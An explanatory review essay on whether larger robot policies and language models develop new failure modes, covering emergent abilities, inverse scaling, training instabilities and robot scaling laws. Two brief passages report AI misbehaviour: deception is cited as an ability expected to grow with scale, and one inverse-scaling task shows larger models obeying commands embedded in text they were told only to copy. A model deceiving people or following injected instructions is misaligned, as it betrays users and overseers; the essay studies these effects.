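# Scaling in robotic control: do new failure modes appear with each tenfold increase in model and data size?

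## What does it mean for a robot controller to fail in a new way at larger scale?

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into what its motors do. Engineers used to write most of that program by hand. Many research groups now train a neural network to do the job instead, and they keep making the networks larger and training them on more data because this worked so well for language models. Some deep-learning researchers warn that a large enough increase in scale brings new behaviours, some of which will be new kinds of failure. Whether this is true of robots depends a good deal on what counts as a new failure.

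In *RoboJEPA*, an October 2026 study from Meta's FAIR laboratory, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained eight networks ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and used each one to control the same robot arm. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident after grasping an object, and dropped it. Models with 2 billion or more kept the gripper closed. On a task that requires holding an object in the air until the trial ends, the smallest model succeeded 2% of the time, the 1-billion model 24%, the 2-billion model 40% and the 8-billion model 50%.

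That is probably not a clean threshold. The 4-billion model scored 30%, worse than the model half its size, and an appendix describes the change in behaviour as gradual. There were also few trials. The stated protocol is 30 episodes per model and task, although no whole number of successes in 30 comes to 2% (all eight scores on this task would fit 50 episodes). More importantly, the warning is about failures that appear with scale, whereas dropping the object is a weakness of the small models that scale reduced. A success rate can't show whether the largest model, having held on to the object, then failed in some way that the small ones never did.

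### Who expects new failures from scale

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, applied the argument to AI. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" when the change is sharp. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that could multiply two-digit numbers although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Only models with enough parameters and training data had such abilities.

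Steinhardt expects "weird and surprising phenomena" as systems grow, with trends breaking more and more often. His four main examples are the rise of machine learning once storage became cheap, the rise of deep networks once computing became cheap, GPT-2 and GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a prompt, and "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to generalise after much longer training. All four are gains rather than breakdowns, and none involves a robot. He concedes in a footnote that selection and recency probably bias the list.

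*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to a claim about failures. It observes that a language model's average prediction error falls smoothly with scale while a specific ability can appear abruptly, much as a season's average temperature is easier to forecast than one day's weather. It adds that large models may have harmful abilities that small ones lack, and that developers may struggle to anticipate them. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) names one such ability, deception, and expects it to become more feasible as models become more capable.

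None of these works ties the surprises to a factor of ten. The claim that a new failure appears at every order of magnitude is much stricter than the claim that scaling up brings surprises. This makes it worth testing, because experimenters know at which scales to look.

Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues that abilities that seem to appear suddenly are often just gains in robustness. It compares a model's output to chip manufacturing, where small errors can enter at each of hundreds or thousands of steps. Robot tasks are also sequences of steps. To move a cup, a robot has to find it, reach it, grasp it, carry it and release it in the right place, so a modest improvement at every step can look like a new skill.

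### How a robot policy learns and runs

A robot policy is a neural network that maps camera images, the robot's state and usually an instruction to motor commands. The usual training method is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a common version. A person steers the real robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and the movements. For each recorded moment, the network predicts the next action from the images and state, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between that prediction and what the person did.

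Such data is expensive because every hour of it occupies a robot and a person. Potter contrasts this with GPT-3, whose developers could scrape about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text from the internet. Robotics has no comparable public dataset. For *Spa-Bench*, a test of how well robots follow spatial instructions, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) collected 1,200 demonstrations of six tabletop tasks, totaling about 5.7 hours.

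During this kind of training, the network's mistakes don't affect the next image it receives, because the images are already recorded. On the robot, each action changes what the cameras see next, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. If the gripper stops a centimetre short, the network must continue from a position that may not appear in any demonstration. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative to imitation, includes the consequences of actions in training: the network acts by trial and error and is adjusted to raise a numerical reward.

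Many of the policies that researchers now scale up are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a large network, called the backbone, that has already been trained on images and text. The backbone encodes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller part, the action head, usually turns the result into motor commands. Tien-Smith and colleagues explain that designs differ. RT-2, an early VLA, treats actions as extra tokens, so it produces movements the way a language model produces words. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters. π0 has a separate action component that generates action chunks, which are short sequences of future commands predicted all at once. With all of these models, developers hope that knowledge from the internet carries over, so that a network trained on ten thousand pictures of mugs needs fewer demonstrations to learn to pick one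 up.

The networks in the gripper case are instead world models, learned dynamics models that predict what will follow from given actions. A separate planner searches for the actions to take. In the real-robot trials of Zholus and colleagues, the planner proposed 4,096 sequences of five actions, the world model predicted where each would lead, and the planner kept the 20 whose predicted outcome looked most like a picture of the goal. It then drew new candidates around those 20. After ten or fifteen rounds, the robot carried out the first two actions and took new pictures, and the planner searched again. So when a small model's robot opened its gripper halfway through a lift, the planner had picked that action, presumably because the model's prediction made letting go look harmless.

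"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of data (in demonstrations or hours), or the training compute (in arithmetic operations, or FLOP). These quantities can grow at different rates. RoboJEPA's models span a factor of about 360 in parameters but nearly 5,000 in training compute. The real-robot trials used the most heavily trained version at each size, so the models differed in both size and training compute. The larger models' firmer grip may be due as much to more training as to more parameters.

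### What counts as a failure mode

A failure mode is a recurring way of failing with an identifiable cause, such as dropping a grasped object. Counting failed trials is not enough to identify failure modes, because two models can both fail half their trials for entirely different reasons. A larger model can also fail less often than a smaller one and still have a fault that the smaller one lacks.

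Researchers have not agreed on a list of failure modes. *Guardian* (2025), a system for detecting robot failures, divides them into planning errors (the wrong object, a missing step, steps in the wrong order) and execution errors, where the plan is sound but the robot fails to carry out a step. *I-FailSense* (2025) separates control errors, caused by imprecise motion, from cases where the robot moves competently but has misunderstood the instruction. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) sorts failures into four modes and also measures how often a policy recovers from a mistake. These schemes overlap but do not match. If a team switches to a finer scheme when it tests its larger model, it will find "new" modes that result from the finer labels.

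A second labelling problem arises because most robot failures are chains of errors. For example, the gripper closes off-centre, the object tilts, the arm drifts, and the object lands on the floor. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classifies each failed trial by its earliest causal error, so this one would count as a bad grasp. That rule makes sense for repairing a robot, but it complicates the study of scale, because a model that nearly always fails at the grasp will rarely be recorded as failing at anything later.

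The unit being counted can also change within a paper. *Failing Forward* (2026) applies a similar earliest-event rule to 150 failed episodes, which it cut into 424 video segments of single attempts, but its table of root causes lists 424 failed episodes. The table records 96 cases (22.6%) of "no action attempted", and it is unclear whether these are trials in which the robot never moved or single attempts within longer trials.

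### Four patterns that look alike

Scale can itself create a failure, for example through delay, because a larger network takes longer to compute. Zholus and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model needed several seconds to produce a multi-step plan, even with many processors working in parallel. Their arm completes each motion before the planner gets a new observation, so when the objects on the table are still, the delay only slows the task. If the parts were on a moving conveyor belt, the same planner would close the gripper where a part used to be, an error that a smaller, faster network might avoid.

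Scale can also reveal a failure that more basic failures had hidden. A robot has to grasp a cup before it can put it down in the wrong place. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a small model grasps the cup in 10 trials out of 100 and misplaces it in 3 of those 10, while a large model grasps it in 90 and misplaces it in 18. The large model is better at placing, since it misplaces 20% of the cups it grasps, compared with 30% for the small model. But misplaced cups make up 64% of its failures, compared with 3% of the small model's, so an engineer watching the large model would reasonably report a new problem. Starting the small model with the cup already in its gripper would show whether it has the same problem. Zholus and colleagues do something like this in one simulated task, where a scripted program grasps the object before the world model takes over.

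A plateau in performance is not a new failure, though it is easy to mistake for one because both appear as trouble at a particular size. In a simulated task with a kitchen appliance in the way, RoboJEPA models below 300 million parameters levelled off at a low score when an old failure, the arm getting stuck on the wrong side of the appliance, stopped becoming less common.

Some failures appear only because someone ran more trials. A gripper that slips on average once in a hundred grasps has a 74% chance of not slipping in 30 trials, but less than a 1% chance of not slipping in 500. If a laboratory's small and large models both slip at this rate, and it tests the small one 30 times and the large one 500 times, the slip will probably look like a new failure that came with the larger model.

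### What evidence would count

An experiment can support the claim that larger scale brings new failures only if it tests the same task and training recipe at several sizes spanning more than one order of magnitude, and classifies the failures as well as counting them. If the recipe changes with size, the recipe may be the cause. Two sizes can show a difference, but they cannot distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. The experiment must also use the same failure categories at every size, and measure the failure rate at any late step of the task only among trials that reached that step.

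Whether a failure shows up in the results also depends on how the task defines success. Zholus and colleagues count a pick-and-place trial as a success if the object ends up at the target, even if the arm dropped it along the way. Their lifting trials fail if the arm drops the object and doesn't recover from the drop before the trial ends. A loose grip can therefore lower the success rate on lifting without affecting the one on pick-and-place.

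Studies tend to meet only one half of the standard. Spa-Bench diagnoses failures well. Its three fully tested policies succeeded in 40.7% to 52.0% of trials when the instruction described an object by an unfamiliar spatial combination ("the upside-down white cup", for a policy whose spatial instructions had never paired those words). On a matched subset of the same scenes, with a plain instruction that required the same movement, they succeeded in 81.7% to 89.2%. The policies could usually perform the movement, so most of the shortfall came from failing to understand the instruction. But the policies differ in architecture, pretraining data and training method, and Tien-Smith and colleagues do not try to isolate the effect of size. RoboJEPA covers one family of models over a wide range of sizes and reports success rates for each, but it describes the failures without counting them.

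The strict claim that a new failure appears with every tenfold increase requires even more evidence, because the pattern has to be tested across several such increases. The range from 22 million to 8 billion parameters contains only two full tenfold increases. Even if a flawless experiment found a new failure at each one, the result could still be a coincidence.

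## Do language models show new failures at each order of magnitude?

Language models offer a longer record for checking the claim. Researchers have compared them across five orders of magnitude in training compute, so if every factor of ten brought a new failure, several should have appeared by now. However, much of the early evidence is about new abilities. Researchers disagree about whether those abilities appeared suddenly, and this matters for failures too, because both are measured with the same kinds of test.

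### Abilities that seemed to switch on

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above chance past some scale. Nobody could have forecast the rise by extending the curve from the small models.

One example is a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models got almost none right across several orders of magnitude in training compute, until the score jumped at 2 × 10²² FLOPs, with the 13-billion-parameter model. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much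 better. Those compute levels are a factor of thirty apart, so a fairly gradual improvement between them could look like a jump.

Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, show that a plateau may not be permanent. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

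### What the scoring does to the curve

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

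| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Someone who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress. Someone who counts perfect answers sees almost nothing for a long time and then a leap.

Schaeffer and colleagues account for model size with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. They assume that the loss (the average prediction error per token) falls as a power of the number of parameters. The chance p of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), and the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is exp(−L × loss). The model size at which the jump appears therefore depends on the length of the answer, since if the answer is twice as long, the loss must be half as large for the model to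 get the same score. If, for illustration, loss halved with every tenfold increase in parameters, doubling the answer's length would move the jump to a model with ten times as many parameters, without any change in the models themselves.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Multiplication and addition showed sharp jumps when only perfect answers counted. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens, removed the jumps. Adding more test questions also showed that even the smallest model got some answers right, but too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities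 appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The paper also produced similar jumps in image networks by using a harsh enough score.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, adds that pooling easy and hard questions into one average can create an apparent threshold even when progress within each group is smoother.

All of this applies fairly directly to robots, because a success rate is more like a count of perfect answers than a count of wrong tokens.

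### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection and replied that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where small errors can't compound over a long answer. That reply is incomplete because multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. The model's top choice is marked right or wrong, however close the probabilities were.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a better reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text and plotted test scores against loss. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in two languages), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, the team replaced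 accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the curves still bent. Because scores climbed gradually after the bend, "jump" is a strong word for the change.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance barely separates easy questions from hard ones and correlates only weakly with the share of perfect answers. A smooth curve on this metric may therefore mean only that the metric is insensitive to what people care about.

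In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. They trained each size of network with hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that could handle longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The same two clusters appeared when they measured error with a continuous score.

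The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but a researcher who trained only one network per size would see either a sudden jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on the seeds. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers. Successful runs appeared quite abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters after they reset some of its layers and retrained it 80 times. A model with 1.5 billion parameters relearned the task every time on the same data.

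Some jumps are real, but the scale at which one appears in a single series of models is partly luck. The same would presumably be true of breakdowns. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities, using continuous measurements of the networks' internals. Its models are small, which makes it harder to tie discontinuities to any particular large scale.

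### Failures that grow with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the organisers received 99 submissions and, after testing them on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, gave prizes to eleven.

One of the winning tasks inserts the word "not" into ordinary questions. For example, it asks what a beagle is not a type of and offers "dog" and "pigeon" as answers. Small models guess more or less at random. Larger models put more probability on "dog" because they have learned that beagles are dogs but miss the negation, and beyond roughly 10²² FLOPs many model families score below chance. This looks like a true failure mode, since the larger models are making an error with an identifiable cause rather than guessing.

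McKenzie and colleagues trace the other winners to related causes. Large models complete a famous phrase from memory when the instruction asks for a different ending, and they repeat reasoning mistakes common in human writing. They also infer the wrong rule from examples that are correct but misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still illustrates this failure with a task about bets. In the task's examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, and the model must then judge a bet whose outcome went against the odds.

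Prompt injection is probably the closest example of a failure that scale creates. In the test, the model must repeat or capitalise each sentence it receives and ignore any command inside it. The smallest models can't do the copying. Performance improves up to about 10²¹ FLOPs, then gets worse as larger models begin to follow the embedded commands. A model has to be fairly good at following instructions before it can fail in this way.

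We can't tell from the contest how common such failures are, because entrants searched for them. The scoring also exaggerates at least one of them. In a logic task called Modus Tollens, accuracy fell from near 100% to near 0% as models grew, but the correct answer to every question was "Yes". A modest shift in a model's leaning from "Yes" to "No" is therefore enough to flip the score.

Many of the declines reversed at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. Scores on six tasks became U-shaped, falling with model size and then rising again. Four tasks kept getting worse, and one improved throughout. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as answering the question without the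 "not". Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it.

The recovery was often partial, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. Each curve also has only four points, one for each size of PaLM. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the four remaining declining curves U-shaped or flat, so the trend depends on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the famous phrases.

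Researchers have since found inverse scaling in benchmarks that were not designed to provoke it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems that show it, making up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark's items. The paper reports a very large effect, but it measures the effect only on those problems, which inflates the estimate.

### When larger vision-language models do worse

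A VLA is usually built on a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, so regressions in these models matter more for robots than a text model's trouble with quotations. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of these vision-language models on the same 29,386 questions from eight standard benchmarks. The models came from four openly available families and ranged from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters.

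The team then took each pair of model sizes within a family and counted, for each category, the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one got right. They recorded a case of inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model led by five or more.

They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of comparisons. Cases were most common, at 14.4%, on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark that includes spatial puzzles across several images. On its jigsaw task, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62%. Cases also appeared in all four families on reasoning across several views of a scene, which a robot with more than one camera also has to do.

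Some of these cases are probably noise. Only 133 of the 375 pass a conventional significance test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Some of the benchmark answers are also wrong or ambiguous, although three of the authors checked a sample of 127 questions and judged, by majority, that 84% were genuine errors by the larger model. Models with the same family name can also differ in their training data and even in the part that processes images, so size may not be the cause.

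Most of the regressions are dips at intermediate sizes. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models of each family, the smaller one scored higher in just 9 of 666 comparisons. On a set of engineering questions about the mechanics of materials, eight InternVL3.5 models, in order of size, scored 28%, 48%, 45%, 31%, 52%, 59%, 62% and 28%. These scores are consistent with a set of only 29 questions, which would make each question worth more than three percentage points. Comparing just two of these models could suggest a new failure or a breakthrough, depending on which two were chosen.

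The team also asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, and the larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. A quarter of the cases still met the criterion, including 42% of those on BLINK. But the smaller model lost accuracy in 251 of the 375 cases, so the gap narrowed partly because the better model got worse. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since the researchers had selected these cases because the smaller model was ahead, and almost any retest would shrink a lead chosen that way. Longer reasoning is also not a safe remedy in general, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

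### Training runs that break down

Scale can also break the training process, so that the developer never gets a usable model. The error may shoot up suddenly and often recover, which is called a loss spike, or it may climb more slowly and stay high. Teams training very large models have reported instabilities that did not occur in their smaller models with the same settings. These seem like the kind of failure that a tenfold increase in scale would introduce.

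*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines two slow breakdowns. One involves attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. The network computes a score, or logit, for each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, then converts the scores into weights. If the scores grow too large, nearly all the weight lands on a single token and training fails. An earlier team had found this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters and fixed it by normalising both lists before multiplying them.

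Wortsman and colleagues produced the same breakdown in much smaller models by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The same fix worked in those models. Without it, the learning rate at which training fails gets lower as models get larger. A team that scales up at a fixed learning rate will therefore reach a size where training fails, and this will look like a failure of large models, even though a higher learning rate would have caused it in a smaller one.

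In the other breakdown, the scores from which the model computes its output probabilities drift to very negative values late in training. The team reproduced it in a model with just 2.4 million parameters.

Every run in which the largest attention score passed about 10,000 broke down. The team fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross that level at a particular learning rate. They trained it, and it failed as predicted. They then looked for poorly documented problems and found that the training signal shrinks as models grow. Eventually it is about as small as a constant that a standard training algorithm adds to avoid dividing by zero, and the updates become too small. Lowering the constant improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

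Loss spikes are harder to link to a particular size. In the research that Wortsman and colleagues review, the loss surface grows steeper during training until the training steps are too large for it. The loss then jumps, and the parameters move to a flatter region where training can resume. Whether a spike occurs depends partly on how quickly the training algorithm's running averages adapt, which the developer also chooses.

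### Where the breaks fall

The known cases fall at irregular scales. Wei and colleagues list the training compute at which 22 abilities first appeared. One appeared between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, none in the next two orders of magnitude, five between 10²² and 10²³, fifteen between 10²³ and 10²⁴, and one above that. The cluster of fifteen is weak evidence that new abilities tend to appear at that particular scale. In ten of those cases, the model that first showed the ability was the largest in its family, so the compute figure mostly reflects how large a model had been built by 2022. Three of the fifteen are also versions of the same exam.

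There is no comparable list for failures. The contest results show two rough turning points, at 10²¹ FLOPs for prompt injection and 10²² for the negated questions. Two points picked from eleven tasks don't establish a regular pattern, even though they happen to be one order of magnitude apart. In the vision-language models, many scores also rise and fall several times as model size increases.

Changing the training data can shift the model size at which an ability appears by more than tenfold. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, a later model trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters. Wei and colleagues, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, likewise warned that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. A robotics team that finds a new failure after a tenfold increase in parameters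 would have to check whether the smaller model also fails that way with a different dataset, success criterion, random seed or learning rate.

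## Does the error of robot policies fall smoothly with more data and larger models?

Several research groups have measured how the error of robot policies changes with more data and parameters. Most of the curves fall smoothly, as a language model's average prediction error does, but few cover even two tenfold increases. A smooth curve lets developers forecast how well a larger policy will work before they pay for it. The curves can also help in the search for new failures, since a sudden bend suggests that something about the policy has changed.

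### How much data robot policies now learn from

RT-1, a policy that Google released in 2022, learned from demonstrations by people operating a robot arm. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) puts these demonstrations at 14 days, or about 340 hours. Dyna-2, a recent model from Dyna Robotics, learned from over 1 million hours of video. That is about three and a half orders of magnitude more data, but most of the increase comes from recording people instead of robots.

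The electronics company Xiaomi trained its VLA, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), on over 100,000 hours of everyday tasks that people recorded using hand-held grippers fitted with sensors. It then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from robots, so that it could control a robot's arms. Generalist AI's blog post *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) credits its 270,000 hours to "data collection devices and robots" without saying how many came from each. For *LDA-1B*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed human and robot recordings, some of them simulated. The Open X-Embodiment dataset contains only robot data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as over 1 million recorded trajectories from 22 kinds of robot.

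| System | Training data | Who or what did the moving | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | about 340 hours | a robot arm | 35 million |
| Open X-Embodiment (a dataset) | over 1 million trajectories | robots | – |
| π0 | about 10,000 hours | robots | 3.3 billion |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours | people and robots, in unstated shares | 1 to 7 billion in scaling tests |
| LDA-1B | over 30,000 hours | people and robots, real and simulated | 1.6 billion |
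| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 hours, then about 10,000 | people, then mostly robots | 2.6 to 10.5 billion |
| Dyna-2 | over 1 million hours | people | – |

An hour of training data contains different information depending on its source. A robot recording includes the robot's own actions, a hand-held gripper records a path that a robot arm can try to follow, and ordinary video shows hands at work but contains no commands. A curve that plots error against hours of human video is therefore a poor guide to how error would change with ten times as much robot data.

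### What a power law predicts

Generalist AI writes its scaling law for data in a standard form:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of training data, and Dc and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. A larger α means the error falls faster as the data grows. If α is 0.2, ten times the data reduces the error to 63% of its original value (a factor of 10^−0.2), and a hundred times the data reduces it to 40%. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times the data.

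If error follows a pure power law, every tenfold increase in data removes the same share of the remaining error, whether the dataset grows from 100 hours to 1,000 or from 100,000 to 1 million. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a departure from it is easy to see.

Some error will remain however much data there is. For example, two people may reach around the same cup on different sides, and no policy can predict which side the next person will choose. Researchers often add a constant to the formula to account for this error. The line then flattens as the error approaches that constant, and further scaling brings smaller gains.

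### What 327 papers add up to

The broadest survey is *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, by Sartor and Thompson (2024). They screened 327 papers for experiments that reported success rates at more than one scale, and found some in only 13%. They defined error as the percentage of failed trials and fitted a separate power law, with a floor, to each experiment with at least three data points. The table gives their average exponents, written as positive numbers to match the formula above. The last column follows from the exponents if the floor is zero.

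| What grew | Experiments | Average exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 53% |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 57% |
| Training compute | 24, all from one paper | 0.141 | 72% |

The equivalent exponents in a 2020 study of language models were 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve notably faster with scale than language models do. This comparison is weak because the language exponents describe average prediction error, while the robot exponents describe failed trials. A small improvement in each prediction can produce a large improvement in the share of fully correct results, as in the earlier example of ten-token answers.

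For data, the power laws explained a median of 93% of the variation in error, against 60% for straight lines. This is less impressive than it looks, because a power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers and a straight line has two. Three are enough to fit almost any three points exactly if the error falls at a slowing rate, and many of these experiments had very few points.

Sartor and Thompson's focus on exponents between 0 and 1 is a bigger problem for anyone looking for new failures. Exponents in that range describe steady gains that gradually shrink, and 87% of the experiments had them. An experiment in which larger models failed more often would fall outside the range, as would one with an extremely steep improvement. The averages include 131 of the 147 data experiments with enough points, but only 34 of the 43 on model size.

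In addition, at least half of the data experiments varied the amount of data by a factor of ten or less, so they could not show whether a second tenfold increase would have the same effect as the first.

More data helped less on unfamiliar tasks. The average data exponent was 0.389 for tasks the robot had seen in training and 0.155 for tasks it had not, so ten times the data would leave 41% of the failures on familiar tasks and 70% on unfamiliar ones. The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%. Raising that to 99% at the overall average exponent would take more than 300,000 times as much data, even if there were no minimum failure rate that more data could not reduce.

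Sartor and Thompson found some apparent thresholds. In 28 of 400 experiments on data or model size, the success rate was 0% at the smallest scale and rose at a larger one. They saw no consistent pattern in these cases and suspect that researchers often leave out tasks on which every trial fails.

### More variety or more of the same

"More data" can mean more demonstrations of the same situation or demonstrations of more situations. Lin and colleagues separated the two by collecting over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and running more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In the two tasks they studied in detail, the robot either pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster, or places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

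The team recorded about 120 demonstrations for each of 32 objects, 32 places, and 32 pairs of a place and an object. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of the objects, places or pairs, and tested each policy 40 times on objects or in places absent from its training data. Human testers gave up to three points for each step of the task. To limit bias, the robot switched at random between policies during testing.

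The gap between the policy's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of objects, places or pairs. Sartor and Thompson quote exponents from 0.446 to 0.844 for these curves, so ten times the variety would leave between 14% and 36% of the gap. But each curve has only six points, which Lin and colleagues judged too few to also fit a floor below which the gap would not fall. They predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, which is 37 times as many as they tested. The prediction fails if there is a floor above 0.01.

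Extra demonstrations of the same situations soon stopped helping. The score levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 pairs and about 1,600 with 32 pairs, or about 50 per pair in both cases. An engineer who kept adding demonstrations in the same few rooms might blame the network for the plateau, but collecting data in new rooms would delay it.

Lin and colleagues also tried different network sizes on the pouring task. From smallest to largest, the three image-processing networks scored 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90, and the three action-generating networks scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. The drop for the largest action network may be chance, although the team also suggests that the smallest one was already large enough, or that this design does not scale well.

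*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a similar contrast for robot bodies. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated walking robots with two, four or six legs, varying features such as leg length and the number of knees. They trained a controller for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained single policies that each imitated the controllers of between 5% and 100% of the training robots. They tested these policies on held-out robots.

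For four- and six-legged robots, performance on unfamiliar bodies levelled off at about 100 training robots. For humanoids, which are less stable, it was still improving at the largest number of robots tested. When the team kept just 5% of the robots and added more recordings of each one, nearly all the benefit came from the first fourfold increase in recordings. The team plotted reward instead of error and didn't fit a formula, so "law" here means little more than an upward trend.

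### How to divide a larger compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot. A poor split can look like a limit on scaling. To find the best split for imitation learning, Pearce and colleagues needed enough data that their networks would not start memorising it. They used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat video game, and trained networks to predict a player's next controller inputs. They used their robot data, the RT-1 recordings, only for world models.

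One design converts each image into 540 tokens, and another compresses it into a single list of numbers. The fitted laws predict that, with ten times the compute, the token-based design will do best with about twice the parameters and five times the data, while the compressed design will do best with about five times the parameters and twice the data.

Pearce and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the networks learn. The token-based network processes 556 tokens at each moment but gets feedback only on the 16 that encode the player's action. It also uses far more computation per action, so a network of a given size takes longer to reach its limit. To test the explanation about feedback, the team trained tiny language models with feedback on only one character in sixteen and only two possible answers. The best division between model size and data shifted strongly towards more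 data.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The token-based models had 2 to 27 million parameters, and all but the smallest were still improving when training ended, so the team had to estimate their scaling law indirectly. For the compressed design, tested at up to 51 million parameters, the same method gives a nearly even split between parameters and data. A robotics team that copies the proportions recommended for another architecture could easily misallocate its compute and progress more slowly.

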